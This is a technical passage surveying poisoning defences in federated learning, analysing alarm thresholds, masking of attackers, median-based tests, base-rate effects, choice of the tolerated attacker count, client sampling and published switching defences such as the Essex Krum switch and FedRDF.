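Comparing a client with itself avoids penalising it for having unusual data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found that honest clients' updates imply a stable data distribution from round to round, while those of attackers vary irregularly. Their server reconstructs sample training data from each update, a technique called gradient inversion, and passes the images through a pre-trained network to obtain feature vectors. It then measures the difference d between a client's current and past features with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of the two sets after a mathematical transformation, and converts it to a similarity:

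S = 2 · cos(tanh(d / 2)) − 1

The similarity is 1 when the two sets match and approaches 0.08 as they diverge. The whole defence took 7.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.5 for the median and 8.7 for Krum.

An attacker who trains on the same wrong labels from the first round could look consistent. The method also needs clients who return often, but a server that draws 100 phones at random from a million sees a given phone only about once in 10,000 rounds. The reconstruction also recovers an approximation of the private data that federated learning is supposed to keep on the device.

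### Honest causes of the same readings

Heterogeneous data lower the cosine similarity between clients' updates and widen the spread of almost every measurement. Measurements also change during training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that honest updates vary less as the model converges, so random noise that blends in at first stands out later. A normal range learned in the opening rounds is therefore too wide by the end, and one learned near the end would cause false alarms at the start. A faulty device, such as one with a broken sensor or corrupted memory, can send the same update as an attacker. The distinction hardly matters within a single round, because the model needs protection from both, but the operator should repair a faulty device rather than ban its owner.

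Concept drift, a change in the data over time, is harder to deal with. A factory that installs new machines will send updates that differ from other factories' updates and from its own earlier ones. Alhelou and colleagues simulated drift in 40% of their clients with no attacker present. Their intrusion detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely reported intrusions, fell from 0.837 to 0.712 when the drift was gradual and to 0.689 when it was sudden. A server that monitored accuracy for signs of attack would have raised a false alarm.

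They explored two tests that compare a client's current data with reference data, one feature at a time. The first was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The second was the population stability index, which divides the values into bins and computes

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of current data in bin i and qᵢ the share of reference data. If a feature moves from an even split between two bins to 70% and 30%, the index is 0.17. At 75% and 25% it is 0.27, above the limit of 0.2 that they used.

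The index measures the size of a change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how unlikely the change would be by chance. In a large data set, even a very small change can be statistically significant. The researchers divided a 5% significance level among 42 features, and each client held about 323,000 records. If the test used all of a client's records, a gap of half a percentage point between the cumulative curves would count as drift.

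Both tests need the clients' raw records. If the server runs them, clients must upload the data that federated learning is designed to keep private. A client could run the tests itself and send only the scores, but an attacker could then report drift to explain away a poisoned update.

The deployed version of the system dropped both tests to save computation and relied on update length. Alhelou and colleagues count it as a strength that this catches abnormal updates from both attacks and drift, but a length test cannot distinguish between the two. The server needs that distinction because it should exclude an attacker's update but may need to learn from a drifting client's, especially if conditions are about to change for the other clients too.

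### What the server must be able to see

Most of these measurements require access to individual updates, which clients might refuse because of gradient inversion. Secure aggregation hides the updates and reveals only their sum. In a simple version, two clients with updates 3 and 5 agree on a random number, say 17. The first sends 3 + 17 = 20 and the second sends 5 − 17 = −12. Neither message reveals an update, but the messages add up to 8, the sum of the updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this protects confidentiality but does not stop clients from submitting adversarial updates.

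| Measurement | What the server must see | Works if only the sum is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each update, or the variance of lengths | Each update's length | No |
| Cosine between clients | Every update | No |
| Cosine with a trusted reference | Every update, plus clean data | Only for the mean update |
| Distribution tests or a trained detector | Statistics of every update | No |
| Accuracy | The global model, plus test data | Yes |
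| Consistency with the past | Every update, linked to a client over time | Only for the mean update |
| Length of the mean update | The sum | Yes |

The measurements still available under secure aggregation are weak signs of attack in rounds with many clients. If 100 clients would send identical updates and one reverses its own, the mean update shrinks by only 2%. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from switching to the median or Krum, which need individual updates.

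One remedy is for each client to prove that its hidden update obeys a rule. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) has clients use zero-knowledge proofs to show the server that their update's length and largest entry (in absolute value) are within set limits, without revealing anything else about the update. The server removes clients whose proofs fail. Each aggregation takes three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier system with 1,000 clients. The tests covered updates of up to about 16,000 numbers, far smaller than most image models. Reversing an update changes neither its length nor the size of its largest entry, so a reversed update would pass.

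Proofs can also let outsiders check the server's work. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use them to show that the server excluded updates by cosine similarity as it had promised. They avoided the median and Krum because sorting and data-dependent choices take a lot of computation to prove. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested. However, the server still receives every update unencrypted, so the method does not resolve the conflict with secure aggregation.

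*PRoVeFL* comes closest to restoring the full range of measurements. In each round, two or more servers jointly generate a random number that no single server knows, and publish it encrypted under a key they share. Each client multiplies its update by this number, without learning it, and sends the encrypted product. The servers compute distances or cosines on these masked updates and decrypt the results, which are still masked. The common multiplier preserves the order of the distances, so the servers can still find the update with the lowest Krum score. In the test with 200 clients, comparing each update with one reference took 0.53 GB of communication, about a fiftieth of what Krum needed.

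The scheme keeps updates private only if at least one server is honest, and Ma and colleagues note that industry has consistently used a single server. The servers also learn more than the sum of the updates, since they can see which updates are close together. The random multiplier prevents the servers from comparing an update's masked length with a fixed limit or with last round's value, but they can still raise an alarm if it is far above the current round's average, because the multiplier scales both equally.

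## Setting the alarm threshold and estimating the number of attackers

Most of the measurements above give the server a score for each client, such as the length of its update. To turn the scores into an alarm, the server needs a threshold. The usual method is to compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the round's scores, and to flag every client whose score exceeds

μ + k·σ

with k typically between 1 and 3. The server doesn't have to know in advance how long a normal update is, and the threshold follows the scores as they change during training. But the attackers' own scores enter both μ and σ, so attackers raise the threshold that is supposed to catch them.

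### Attackers who hide one another

Suppose eight honest clients send updates of length 1 and two attackers send updates of length 101. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 40, so with k = 2 the threshold is 21 + 2 × 40 = 101, and neither attacker exceeds it. If the attackers send updates of length 1,000,001 instead, the mean is 200,001, the standard deviation is 400,000, and the threshold is 1,000,001, so again neither attacker exceeds it.

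The general case is as simple. Let a share q of the clients have scores that lie M above the honest score, which is the same for all honest clients. The mean is then qM above the honest score, and the standard deviation is M·√(q(1 − q)). The attackers exceed the mean by (1 − q)·M, which in standard deviations is

(1 − q)·M / (M·√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q)/q)

M cancels, so the size of the attack makes no difference. The server flags these attackers only when √((1 − q)/q) is greater than k, which means when

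q < 1 / (1 + k²)

Honest scores that vary make detection harder still, because they add to σ.

| k | Share at which equally large attackers escape | Share of honest clients above the threshold, if scores follow a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |

Statisticians call this effect masking, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists it as an issue with outlier tests. Attackers with different scores can also benefit from it, since the one with the largest score may set off the alarm while hiding the others.

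The same expression appears in Cantelli's inequality, by which at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of values can lie k or more standard deviations above their mean. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, cite the inequality to support a threshold of k = 2. Their server feeds random noise through each client's model and scores how far the model's internal responses differ from the global model's. But the inequality also limits how many clients the server can flag. They tested 50 clients with up to 20% attackers, which is exactly the limit for k = 2. At that share the server can flag at most nine clients, so at least one of the ten attackers goes unflagged in every round. Accuracy still stayed fairly stable, but they did not test a larger share.

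*Kick Bad Guys Out!*, by Han, Wu and colleagues, tested six values of k from 0.5 to 3 with 40% attackers and found that 0.5 worked best. The limit explains this result, because at 40%, equally large attackers stand only 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, and a server using k = 1.5 or more misses all of them. With k = 0.5, however, the server would discard about three in ten honest clients in a clean round, as the last column of the table shows. Han and colleagues reduce this damage by running the test only when an earlier check finds the round suspicious.

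### Small rounds

A single attacker among n clients is a share of 1/n, for which the formula gives √(n − 1). No score can exceed the mean by more than that many standard deviations. With five clients the maximum is 2, so an alarm with k = 2 never fires, and with ten clients the same is true at k = 3. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) warned in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that certain popular rules cannot identify gross outliers in some situations.

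If the server uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, the limit is slightly lower at (n − 1)/√n, or 2.85 for ten clients. Han and colleagues use this version with ten clients by default and call their test the 3σ rule, although with k = 3 it could not flag any of them.

Lowering k leads to the opposite error, flagging honest clients. Suppose five honest clients send updates of length 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so with k = 1 the threshold is 13.41. The server flags the last client, even though its update is the longest only because one of the five has to be.

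### An alarm based on the median

The mean and standard deviation fail because a few large values can move both. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, replaces them with two medians. *XFED* (2026), which describes a poisoning attack, sets out the test:

1. Find the median m of the scores.
2. Compute each score's distance from m, and take the median of these distances. This is the MAD.
3. Flag a score x if |x − m| / (1.4826 · MAD) is above 3.5.

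Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommended the cut-off of 3.5. An alarm for long updates needs only the upper side of the test. The MAD stays stable as long as fewer than half of the scores are extreme.

For the five honest lengths, m is 12, the distances from m are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. The threshold is 12 + 3.5 × 1.4826, or about 17.2, so the server flags nobody. The next table adds attackers.

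| Lengths of the five updates | Flagged with mean + 1σ | Flagged with mean + 2σ | Flagged with the median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 (all honest) | 14 | None | None |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 100 | 100 | None | 100 |
| 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | Both attackers | None | Both attackers |

The median-based test is right in all three rows. Attackers can still raise its threshold, but only by a limited amount. In the last row they double the MAD to 2, which raises the threshold to 22.4, so two attackers who both sent updates of length 22 would escape detection. If the threshold were the mean plus two standard deviations, the same two attackers could send updates of any length without being detected.

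Heterogeneous data cause more trouble. Suppose three honest clients with similar data have scores of 10, 10.1 and 10.2, and two honest clients with different data have scores of 13 and 14. The MAD is only 0.2 and the threshold is 11.2, so the server flags the last two clients. If more than half the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and every other score counts as an outlier, however close it is to the median. An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum for the MAD, based on rounds that were probably clean.

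### False alarms when attacks are rare

The thresholds so far apply to one client at a time, but a switching server has to assess the whole round. If it raises the alarm when any client crosses the threshold, each additional client makes a false alarm more likely. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single normally distributed value has a 0.135% probability of exceeding its mean by three standard deviations. For the largest of 40 values the probability is 5.3%, and for the largest of 100 it is 12.6%. A server with 100 clients and k = 3 would therefore raise a false alarm in about one in eight clean rounds.

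Reducing false alarms to one clean round in 100 requires raising k to about 3.7. But by the earlier formula, equally large attackers then escape once they make up about 7% of the round, compared with 10% for k = 3. With this kind of alarm, reducing false alarms always lowers the share of attackers needed to escape detection.

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers are active in 1% of rounds, which is roughly what a server sees when it draws 100 clients from a population with 0.01% attackers. The alarm detects 96% of attacked rounds and also goes off in 5% of clean ones. In 10,000 rounds, the server correctly detects 96 of the 100 attacked rounds and raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 clean ones. Only 96 of the 591 alarms are real, or about one in six. In general, with p the share of rounds under attack, d the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate,

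share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·α)

| Share of rounds under attack | Share of alarms that are real (d = 96%, α = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

At an attack frequency of 1%, perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reaches the same conclusion about computer networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% are real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to ignore all alarms at that rate.

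When a server changes its aggregation rule automatically, the only harm from a false alarm is the accuracy lost by using a robust rule when nobody attacks. Acting on alarms is worthwhile if the share that are real is above the break-even share p* calculated earlier. For the median on FEMNIST, p* was 2.6% for the min-max attack and 14% when 20% of clients sent random weights, so acting is worthwhile in both cases if 16% of alarms are real, though only narrowly in the second. When 5% of clients sent random weights, p* was 71%, so the server should ignore such alarms and keep averaging. These break-even figures come from whole training runs, so they are only a rough guide for a single round.

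An operator would need a much higher share of real alarms before using them to exclude clients permanently. Waiting for two alarms in a row is one way to raise that share. If false alarms in successive rounds are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and 79% of the double alarms are real when attacks last for at least two rounds. However, by then the server has already averaged one round of poisoned updates. Independence is also doubtful where the same hospitals or factories take part in every round, because a client with unusual data will look unusual in the next round too.

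### Guessing the number of attackers

After an alarm, a server that uses Krum or the trimmed mean has to set f, the number of attackers to tolerate. The actual number of attackers, a, is unknown, and setting f too low has very different consequences from setting it too high.

When five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 100, a trimmed mean set to tolerate one attacker (f = 1) drops 0.8 and one of the 100s, and returns the mean of the rest, which is about 34. With f = 2, it drops the two lowest values and both 100s, and returns 1.1. Chen and colleagues proved that for any f there is a rule that tolerates f attackers but offers no guarantee against more, and they give the trimmed mean as the typical example. When f is below the actual number of attackers, there are learning problems on which the model's loss grows without limit, from any starting point and with any constant step size, even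 though these problems satisfy all the assumptions that normally ensure convergence.

Setting f too high has a milder effect. A rule that tolerates f attackers also tolerates fewer, but the minimum worst-case ratio of squared error to variance, f/(n − a − f), increases with f. With n = 16 clients and a = 4 attackers, the minimum is 0.5 for f = 4 and 1.4 for f = 7. The researchers also constructed a rule whose worst-case ratio is within a factor of 84 of this minimum. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours (counting the update itself) and then applies Krum. The expression therefore has the right form, but a factor of 84 is too large for it to predict a particular system's error.

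Their CIFAR-10 test with four noisy clients, run for every f from 0 to 7, shows how unequal the two errors are in practice.

| f (values trimmed at each end) | Very different client data | Moderately different | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.01% | 10.11% | 10.01% |
| 1 | 12.85% | 10.04% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 9.17% | 10.00% | 9.85% |
| 3 | 11.46% | 23.98% | 25.70% |
| 4 (correct) | 54.58% | 74.19% | 75.80% |
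| 5 | 49.83% | 73.53% | 75.77% |
| 6 | 47.65% | 72.62% | 74.35% |
| 7 | 43.69% | 72.45% | 74.02% |

Guessing three attackers instead of four lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points. Guessing five lowered it by 4.8 points when the clients' data differed widely and by less than one point otherwise.

Trimming three values at each end can fail to remove four attackers, even though it discards six values in total. Each attacker's noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all four have the same sign for one parameter in eight. If their values are much larger in magnitude than the honest ones, all four then lie at the same end, and trimming removes only three of them. Corrupting an eighth of the parameters in every round was enough to ruin the model, and attackers who agreed on a sign beforehand could corrupt all of them.

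The asymmetry gives a rough rule for choosing f. In the column for very different data, setting f one too high loses 4.8 points and setting it one too low loses 43.1. Raising f by one is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a shortfall is above 4.8/(4.8 + 43.1), or about 10%. For moderately different data, the figure is about 1%. Unless the server has good evidence about the number of attackers, it should choose f near the top of the plausible range.

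A switching server would lose less by doing this than a server that always uses a robust rule. When nobody attacked, the trimmed mean with f = 7 lost 22 points on very different data. A server that used it only in the 5% of clean rounds with a false alarm would lose about one point, if the loss is proportional to the number of rounds.

If the alarm threshold is the mean plus k standard deviations, estimating f by counting the flagged clients is dangerous because it underestimates the number of attackers. With 100 clients and k = 2, the server can never flag more than 19 of them. If 30 attackers send equally large updates, it flags none of them and the round appears clean. A count based on the median and MAD doesn't have this limit while attackers are in the minority, although it still misses any attacker whose updates look normal.

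### Rounds with more attackers than the population suggests

An operator who knew the share of attackers in the whole population could still choose the wrong f, because the server works with a sample. Suppose 30 of 200 clients are attackers, which is 15%. The server draws ten clients in each round and uses a trimmed mean with f = 3, so it tolerates 30%, twice the population's share. The probability of drawing exactly i attackers among m clients from a population of N with A attackers is

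C(A, i) · C(N − A, m − i) / C(N, m)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Here N = 200, A = 30 and m = 10. Adding up the probabilities for four or more attackers gives 4.5%. If a round with four attackers occurs, and the six honest clients send 1 while the attackers send 100, the trimmed mean drops three values at each end and returns the average of 1, 1, 1 and 100, which is 25.75. In 100 rounds, the server should expect four or five rounds like this, and the probability of at least one is 99%.

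Larger samples stay closer to the population. With 50 clients per round and the same tolerance of 30%, attackers exceed the limit in only about one round in 3,700.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, study systems in which the server cannot choose its sample size, such as satellite networks where clients are only sometimes in contact. They take 200 clients, 15% of them attackers, and let each client join a round with probability 2%, so a round has four clients on average. Attackers make up at least 33% of the participants in 21% of non-empty rounds. At that rate, the probability of at least one such round in ten non-empty rounds is about 91%.

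The 33% threshold is stricter than some rules need. Maric and Abbas's simulations use the median, which breaks down only when attackers make up half of a round. By their own formula, this happens in about 10% of rounds when each client has a 2% probability of taking part, and in about 5% when the probability is 3%, the value used in most of the simulations. They give a risk of about 21% for 3% participation as well, but the formula gives about 16% for the 33% threshold. The risk for the median is therefore real but smaller than the headline figure.

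In the simulations, the attackers reversed the signs of their updates. The squared error of the model's parameters fell below 0.001 with 30% participation but remained near 0.01 with 3%. Part of this difference would exist without attackers, since the median of six updates is noisier than the median of 60. Maric and Abbas then had the server discard every round with fewer than eight clients. This removed the spikes in the error but slowed training greatly, because about three rounds in four have fewer than eight clients at 3% participation. Holding updates on the server until at least eight had arrived gave the same protection without the slowdown.

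A minimum of eight clients does not make a round safe, because if 15% of the population are attackers, they make up at least half of an eight-client round about 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that clients take part independently and that attackers are no more likely to take part than honest clients. Maric and Abbas point out that satellites come into view in groups, which breaks the first assumption. If the second is wrong and attackers take part twice as often as honest clients, their expected share of a round rises from 15% to 26%.

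Where the server does control the sample size, it can choose the sample and f together. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a condition under which the number of attackers stays at or below f in all T rounds with probability P. If q is the share of attackers in the population, and f/m lies between q and one half, it is enough that the sample size m satisfies

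m ≥ ln(T / (1 − P)) / D(f/m, q)

D(x, q) = x · ln(x/q) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − q))

D measures how far the tolerated share x lies above the true share q. The larger D is, the smaller the sample can be. But very small samples are dangerous. If the server drew one client per round from a population with 10% attackers, the probability of drawing only honest clients in 500 rounds would be 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³.

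For 150 clients with 15 attackers, 500 rounds and P = 99%, Allouah and colleagues calculate that the server must sample at least 26 clients, and they set f to 11. The server then tolerates 42% attackers in each sample, although only 10% of all clients are attackers. Their condition is cautious, since the exact probabilities show that f = 9 would be enough. But even with f = 9, the minimum worst-case ratio f/(n − a − f) is 0.64 in a typical round with three attackers among the 26 clients, compared with 0.125 if all 150 clients took part with f = 15. With f = 11, the ratio in that typical round rises to 0.92.

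In a test on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 clients, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. For 1,000 clients with 20% attackers, sampling about 200 brings the guaranteed error to within a constant factor of the best possible, so sampling more adds communication but little robustness.

Sampling also affects the alarm. In the example where the server draws ten clients from a population with 15% attackers, 46% of rounds contain at least two attackers. Two out of ten is 20%, the share at which attackers with equally large updates escape an alarm with k = 2. In those rounds, the alarm could not detect such attackers however large their updates were, and the server would keep averaging.

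## Switching between averaging and a robust rule in each round

The simplest adaptive defence averages by default and changes its procedure only in rounds when an alarm of this kind goes off. Three published systems work this way. One from the University of Essex switches from averaging to Krum, FedRDF switches to its Fourier rule, and CustodianFL removes suspicious clients and averages the rest.

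### Update length as the trigger for Krum

Alhelou and colleagues built the Essex system for industrial sites that jointly train an intrusion detector. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal network traffic and reports an intrusion when it reproduces a record badly. The server works as follows:

1. In round 1, it averages the clients' parameters without any test.
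2. From round 2, it computes the length of each client's parameter vector, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these lengths.
3. It flags every client whose length exceeds μ + kσ, with k = 1 in the deployed version.
4. If it flags nobody, it averages. Otherwise it runs Krum, with f set to the number of flagged clients.

In a simulation, 40% of the clients multiplied their updates by 50. Precision is the share of reported intrusions that are real, recall is the share of real intrusions that the detector reports, and F1 combines the two.

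| Rule | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 0.8373 | 0.9877 | 0.7266 |
| Averaging, under attack | 0.4275 | 0.2719 | 1.0000 |
| Median, under attack | 0.8207 | 0.9884 | 0.7017 |
| Krum, under attack | 0.8270 | 0.9885 | 0.7108 |

The attacked model, with an F1 of 0.4275, had probably stopped distinguishing intrusions from normal records. The other two columns match a detector that reports every record as an intrusion, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of intrusions in the data. The switch scored 0.827, the same as constant Krum, as expected if the alarm goes off in every attacked round. Sign-flipping and two other attacks gave similar results, with averaging at 0.43 to 0.52 and the robust rules at 0.82 to 0.83.

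The system still worked with 40% attackers (F1 = 0.821) but failed at 50% (F1 = 0.434). Alhelou and colleagues attribute the failure to the theoretical limit of median-based defences. But the detector has the same limit, since with k = 1 it misses attackers whose updates are equally long once they make up half the clients, so the experiment cannot show which part failed first. Repeating it with k = 1.5 would distinguish the two explanations, because the detector's limit would fall to 31% while Krum's would not change.

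Setting f to the number of flagged clients causes another problem in small groups. Suppose the five clients from the introduction send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 100. The threshold is 89.1, so the server correctly flags both attackers and runs Krum with f = 2. Krum then scores each update by its distance to its n − f − 2 = 1 nearest neighbour. The attackers' updates are identical, so they have the lowest scores and Krum returns 100. If the server had flagged only one attacker, f would be 1, each score would include two neighbours, and Krum would return 1.0. Krum's guarantee needs at least 2f + 3 clients, or seven when f = 2, but the algorithm doesn't check this. Krum still withstood the 50-fold scaling in the simulation, perhaps because scaling two different updates also multiplies the distance between them.

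### Four rounds on Raspberry Pis

Alhelou and colleagues also tested the system on five Raspberry Pi 3s, small computers with less than 1 GB of memory each, with a laptop as the server. One client scaled its update tenfold, and another flipped the signs of its update. The sign-flipping client and one other client had drifting data.

| Round | Rule used | Clients flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaging | No test | 0.836 |
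| 2 | Krum | 2 | 0.831 |
| 3 | Krum | 1 | 0.824 |
| 4 | Krum | 1 | 0.820 |

The paper's main result for 40% attackers, 0.828, is the average of these scores. It includes the first round, when the server had no defence. The score in that round was still almost as high as in the simulation without an attack, so the attackers were probably inactive. The three Krum rounds average 0.825. The score fell in every round, and four rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off.

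The attack was also milder than it sounds. In round 2, the mean length was 38.3 and the standard deviation 17.4, which put the threshold at 55.7. For two of the five lengths to exceed it, both must be at most about 63, and the other three must average between 24 and 27. The flagged vectors were therefore less than three times as long as the rest. A client that multiplied its whole parameter vector by ten would have stood out far more, so the scaling must have applied only to the change from the old model.

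The deployed switch also responds to drift differently from the version that Alhelou and colleagues tested in development. That version reduced the weight of drifting clients to 1/(1 + drift score) and had them train for two extra passes over recent data. This raised F1 from 0.712 to 0.825 under gradual drift and from 0.689 to 0.819 under sudden drift. The deployed version instead runs Krum, which returns one client's parameters and discards those of the other four, whether or not those clients are drifting. Alhelou and colleagues do not report testing this response when there is drift but no attack.

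### When switching saves computing time

Using averaging instead of Krum in clean rounds might improve this system's accuracy by only about one point, since Krum under attack scored one point below averaging without an attack. Alhelou and colleagues give more weight to the time saved. They measured 2 to 3 seconds per round for detection, 1 second for averaging and 8 seconds for Krum. They reported that the switching system averaged 4 to 5 seconds per round, which they describe as a saving of 44% to 56% over constant Krum.

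The reported timings do not support the published average time per round. Round 1 took 1 second because the server ran no test. Each of the other three rounds took 10 to 11 seconds, with 2 to 3 seconds for detection and 8 for Krum. The average over the four rounds is about 8 seconds, which is no better than running Krum every time. The published figure assumes that the server used averaging in 60% of rounds, but it did so in only one of the four. Even with a 60/40 split, the average round would take 5.8 to 6.8 seconds once detection is included, which is 15% to 28% less than running Krum every time.

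The break-even point is easy to work out. Let d, F and K be the times for detection, averaging and Krum, and let a be the share of rounds with an alarm, whether real or false. The switch is faster than constant Krum if

d + a·K + (1 − a)·F < K

which means

a < 1 − d / (K − F)

With K − F = 7 seconds, the limit is 71% if detection takes 2 seconds and 57% if it takes 3. In the trial, the alarm went off in 75% of rounds, including every round in which the server tested for an attack.

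Fewer attacks would not have helped much, because a threshold of one standard deviation is very sensitive. If five honest clients have vector lengths that follow a normal distribution, at least one exceeds μ + σ in about 90% of rounds. This holds however similar the lengths are, because the threshold moves closer to the mean as their spread shrinks. Even without attacks, the Essex switch would therefore take 9 to 10 seconds per round, more than constant Krum, and would still lose accuracy by using Krum nearly all the time.

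A higher k reduces false alarms but also limits detection. If two of five clients are attackers with equally long updates, those lengths are 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, so k must be below 1.22 to detect them. At k = 1.22, five honest clients still set off the alarm in 68% of rounds, which is close to or above the limit of 57% to 71%. With five clients, this test cannot both detect two such attackers and save a useful amount of time.

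Larger groups have more to gain. Suppose one pass over a parameter vector counts as one unit of work. Computing the lengths and averaging each take n units, and Krum needs a distance for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The limit becomes

a < 1 − 2 / (n − 3)

This is zero for five clients, 71% for ten and 98% for 100. The operator of a 100-client system could save time even with frequent alarms, but would have to raise k, because with k = 1 at least one client would exceed the threshold in almost every round.

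The measured times are also a poor measure of how much computation the aggregation needs. The autoencoder has only about 4,000 parameters, so Krum's ten distances require roughly 40,000 subtractions, which a laptop can do in a small fraction of a second. Most of the 8 seconds must have gone on other work, perhaps reading and writing the files through which the machines communicated. The laptop did the aggregation, so speeding it up would not reduce the clients' computing load, although Alhelou and colleagues present the saving as critical for battery-powered devices.

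Whether switching saves time also depends on which robust rule the server uses. The median takes little more computation than the mean, so K − F is small, and even a fast detector could take more time than it saves.

### FedRDF's test of a random subset

FedRDF's case for switching rests on accuracy. Mármol Campos and colleagues found that their Fourier rule scored 1.7 points below averaging when nobody attacked, and they designed the switch to recover that loss. In each round, the server does the following:

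1. For one parameter of the model, it collects the values that all the clients sent.
2. It draws a random subset of S of these values and compares it with the remaining values in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between two samples from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a rejection.
3. It repeats step 2 with C different subsets and computes the share of rejections.
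4. It does the same for every other parameter and averages the shares. If the average is above a threshold α, it uses the Fourier rule, and otherwise it averages the updates.

This description follows the preprint's text, but the pseudocode differs. The pseudocode averages the p-values themselves and chooses plain averaging when their mean is below the threshold. Random splits usually give p-values far above the thresholds used in the experiments, so a server that followed the pseudocode would use the Fourier rule in every round.

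A more fundamental problem with the version in the text is that its comparison does not change when an attack begins. Attackers' values are as likely to fall into the random subset as into the remainder, so both parts are samples of the same mixture.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends only on the order of the clients' values, not on the distances between them. Suppose six clients have the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for one parameter, and the server draws three of them. The statistic reaches its maximum of 1 in only two of the 20 possible draws, when the server draws the three smallest values or the three largest. If two attackers replace 5 and 6 with 1,000 and 1,001, the order doesn't change, so all 20 draws give the same statistics as before.

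As long as no two clients send exactly the same value, a random draw gives every arrangement of ranks the same probability, for any number of clients. The chance of a rejection is therefore the same with no attackers or with 50, and the test is designed to keep it at or below 5%. Equal values can only lower the statistic. In the min-max attack, all attackers send the same vector, which would make rejections rarer and make the server use averaging more often, the rule this attack damages most.

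The mistake is the random split, not the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. MESAS uses the same test but splits the clients at the median of their scores, so the two halves differ if attackers distort one side. A server could also compare this round's values with those from an earlier, trusted round. With 100 clients in each round, a gap of about 0.19 between the two cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level. Twenty attackers who all sent values above the honest ones would produce a gap of about 0.2, just enough to detect, but ten would produce only about 0.1. This comparison would also react to the normal movement of parameters during training.

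### What the threshold results show

Mármol Campos and colleagues tested four thresholds from 0.02 to 0.035, all just below the 5% rejection rate that chance alone can produce. The next table compares the lowest and highest thresholds with a server that always uses the Fourier rule, when attackers send random weights. Each entry is a difference in percentage points, and a plus sign means better than always using the Fourier rule.

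| Share of attackers | Switch, α = 0.02 | Switch, α = 0.035 | Constant averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| 10% | +0.4 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 20% | −0.8 | −5.2 | −13.4 |
| 30% | −0.6 | −11.9 | −23.0 |
| 40% | −0.3 | −18.2 | −31.1 |
| 50% | −1.9 | −27.8 | −41.0 |

They chose α = 0.02 because it had the best mean accuracy across the different shares of attackers, 84.1% for random weights and 83.5% for min-max. Using the Fourier rule in every round does slightly better, at 84.5% and 83.8%. These differences are smaller than the variation of about a point between repeated tests, so switching appears to have made no measurable difference. The chosen threshold was also the lowest they tried. Lowering it further would make the server use the Fourier rule more often, until it never averaged.

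The results for α = 0.035 are consistent with a switch that cannot detect attackers. A working detector should notice 50 attackers more easily than ten, but the switch's accuracy loss rose from 47% of constant averaging's loss with 10% attackers to 68% with 50%. Under min-max, its accuracy fell from 81.1% with 10% attackers to 27.0% with 40%. These figures fit a server that averages in a certain share of rounds whether or not there is an attack, although accuracy does not fall in exact proportion to the number of averaged rounds.

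Accuracy is also very sensitive to the threshold α. With 30% attackers using min-max, raising α from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 49.3%, while raising it further to 0.03 gave 65.4%. An operator trying to recover less than two points of accuracy could lose 33 by setting α slightly too high.

Mármol Campos and colleagues say that the test sometimes selects the wrong rule because it is probabilistic, and they call it an initial approach. They also describe how the switch would respond if clients became malicious partway through training, but in their experiments attackers were either active in every round or absent. They published a journal version in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint.

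FedRDF's switch doesn't save time either. The Fourier rule sorts the clients' values for each parameter once, and so does a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The server runs C tests per parameter, so detection takes at least about as long as the Fourier rule it is meant to avoid.

### CustodianFL's gate and filter

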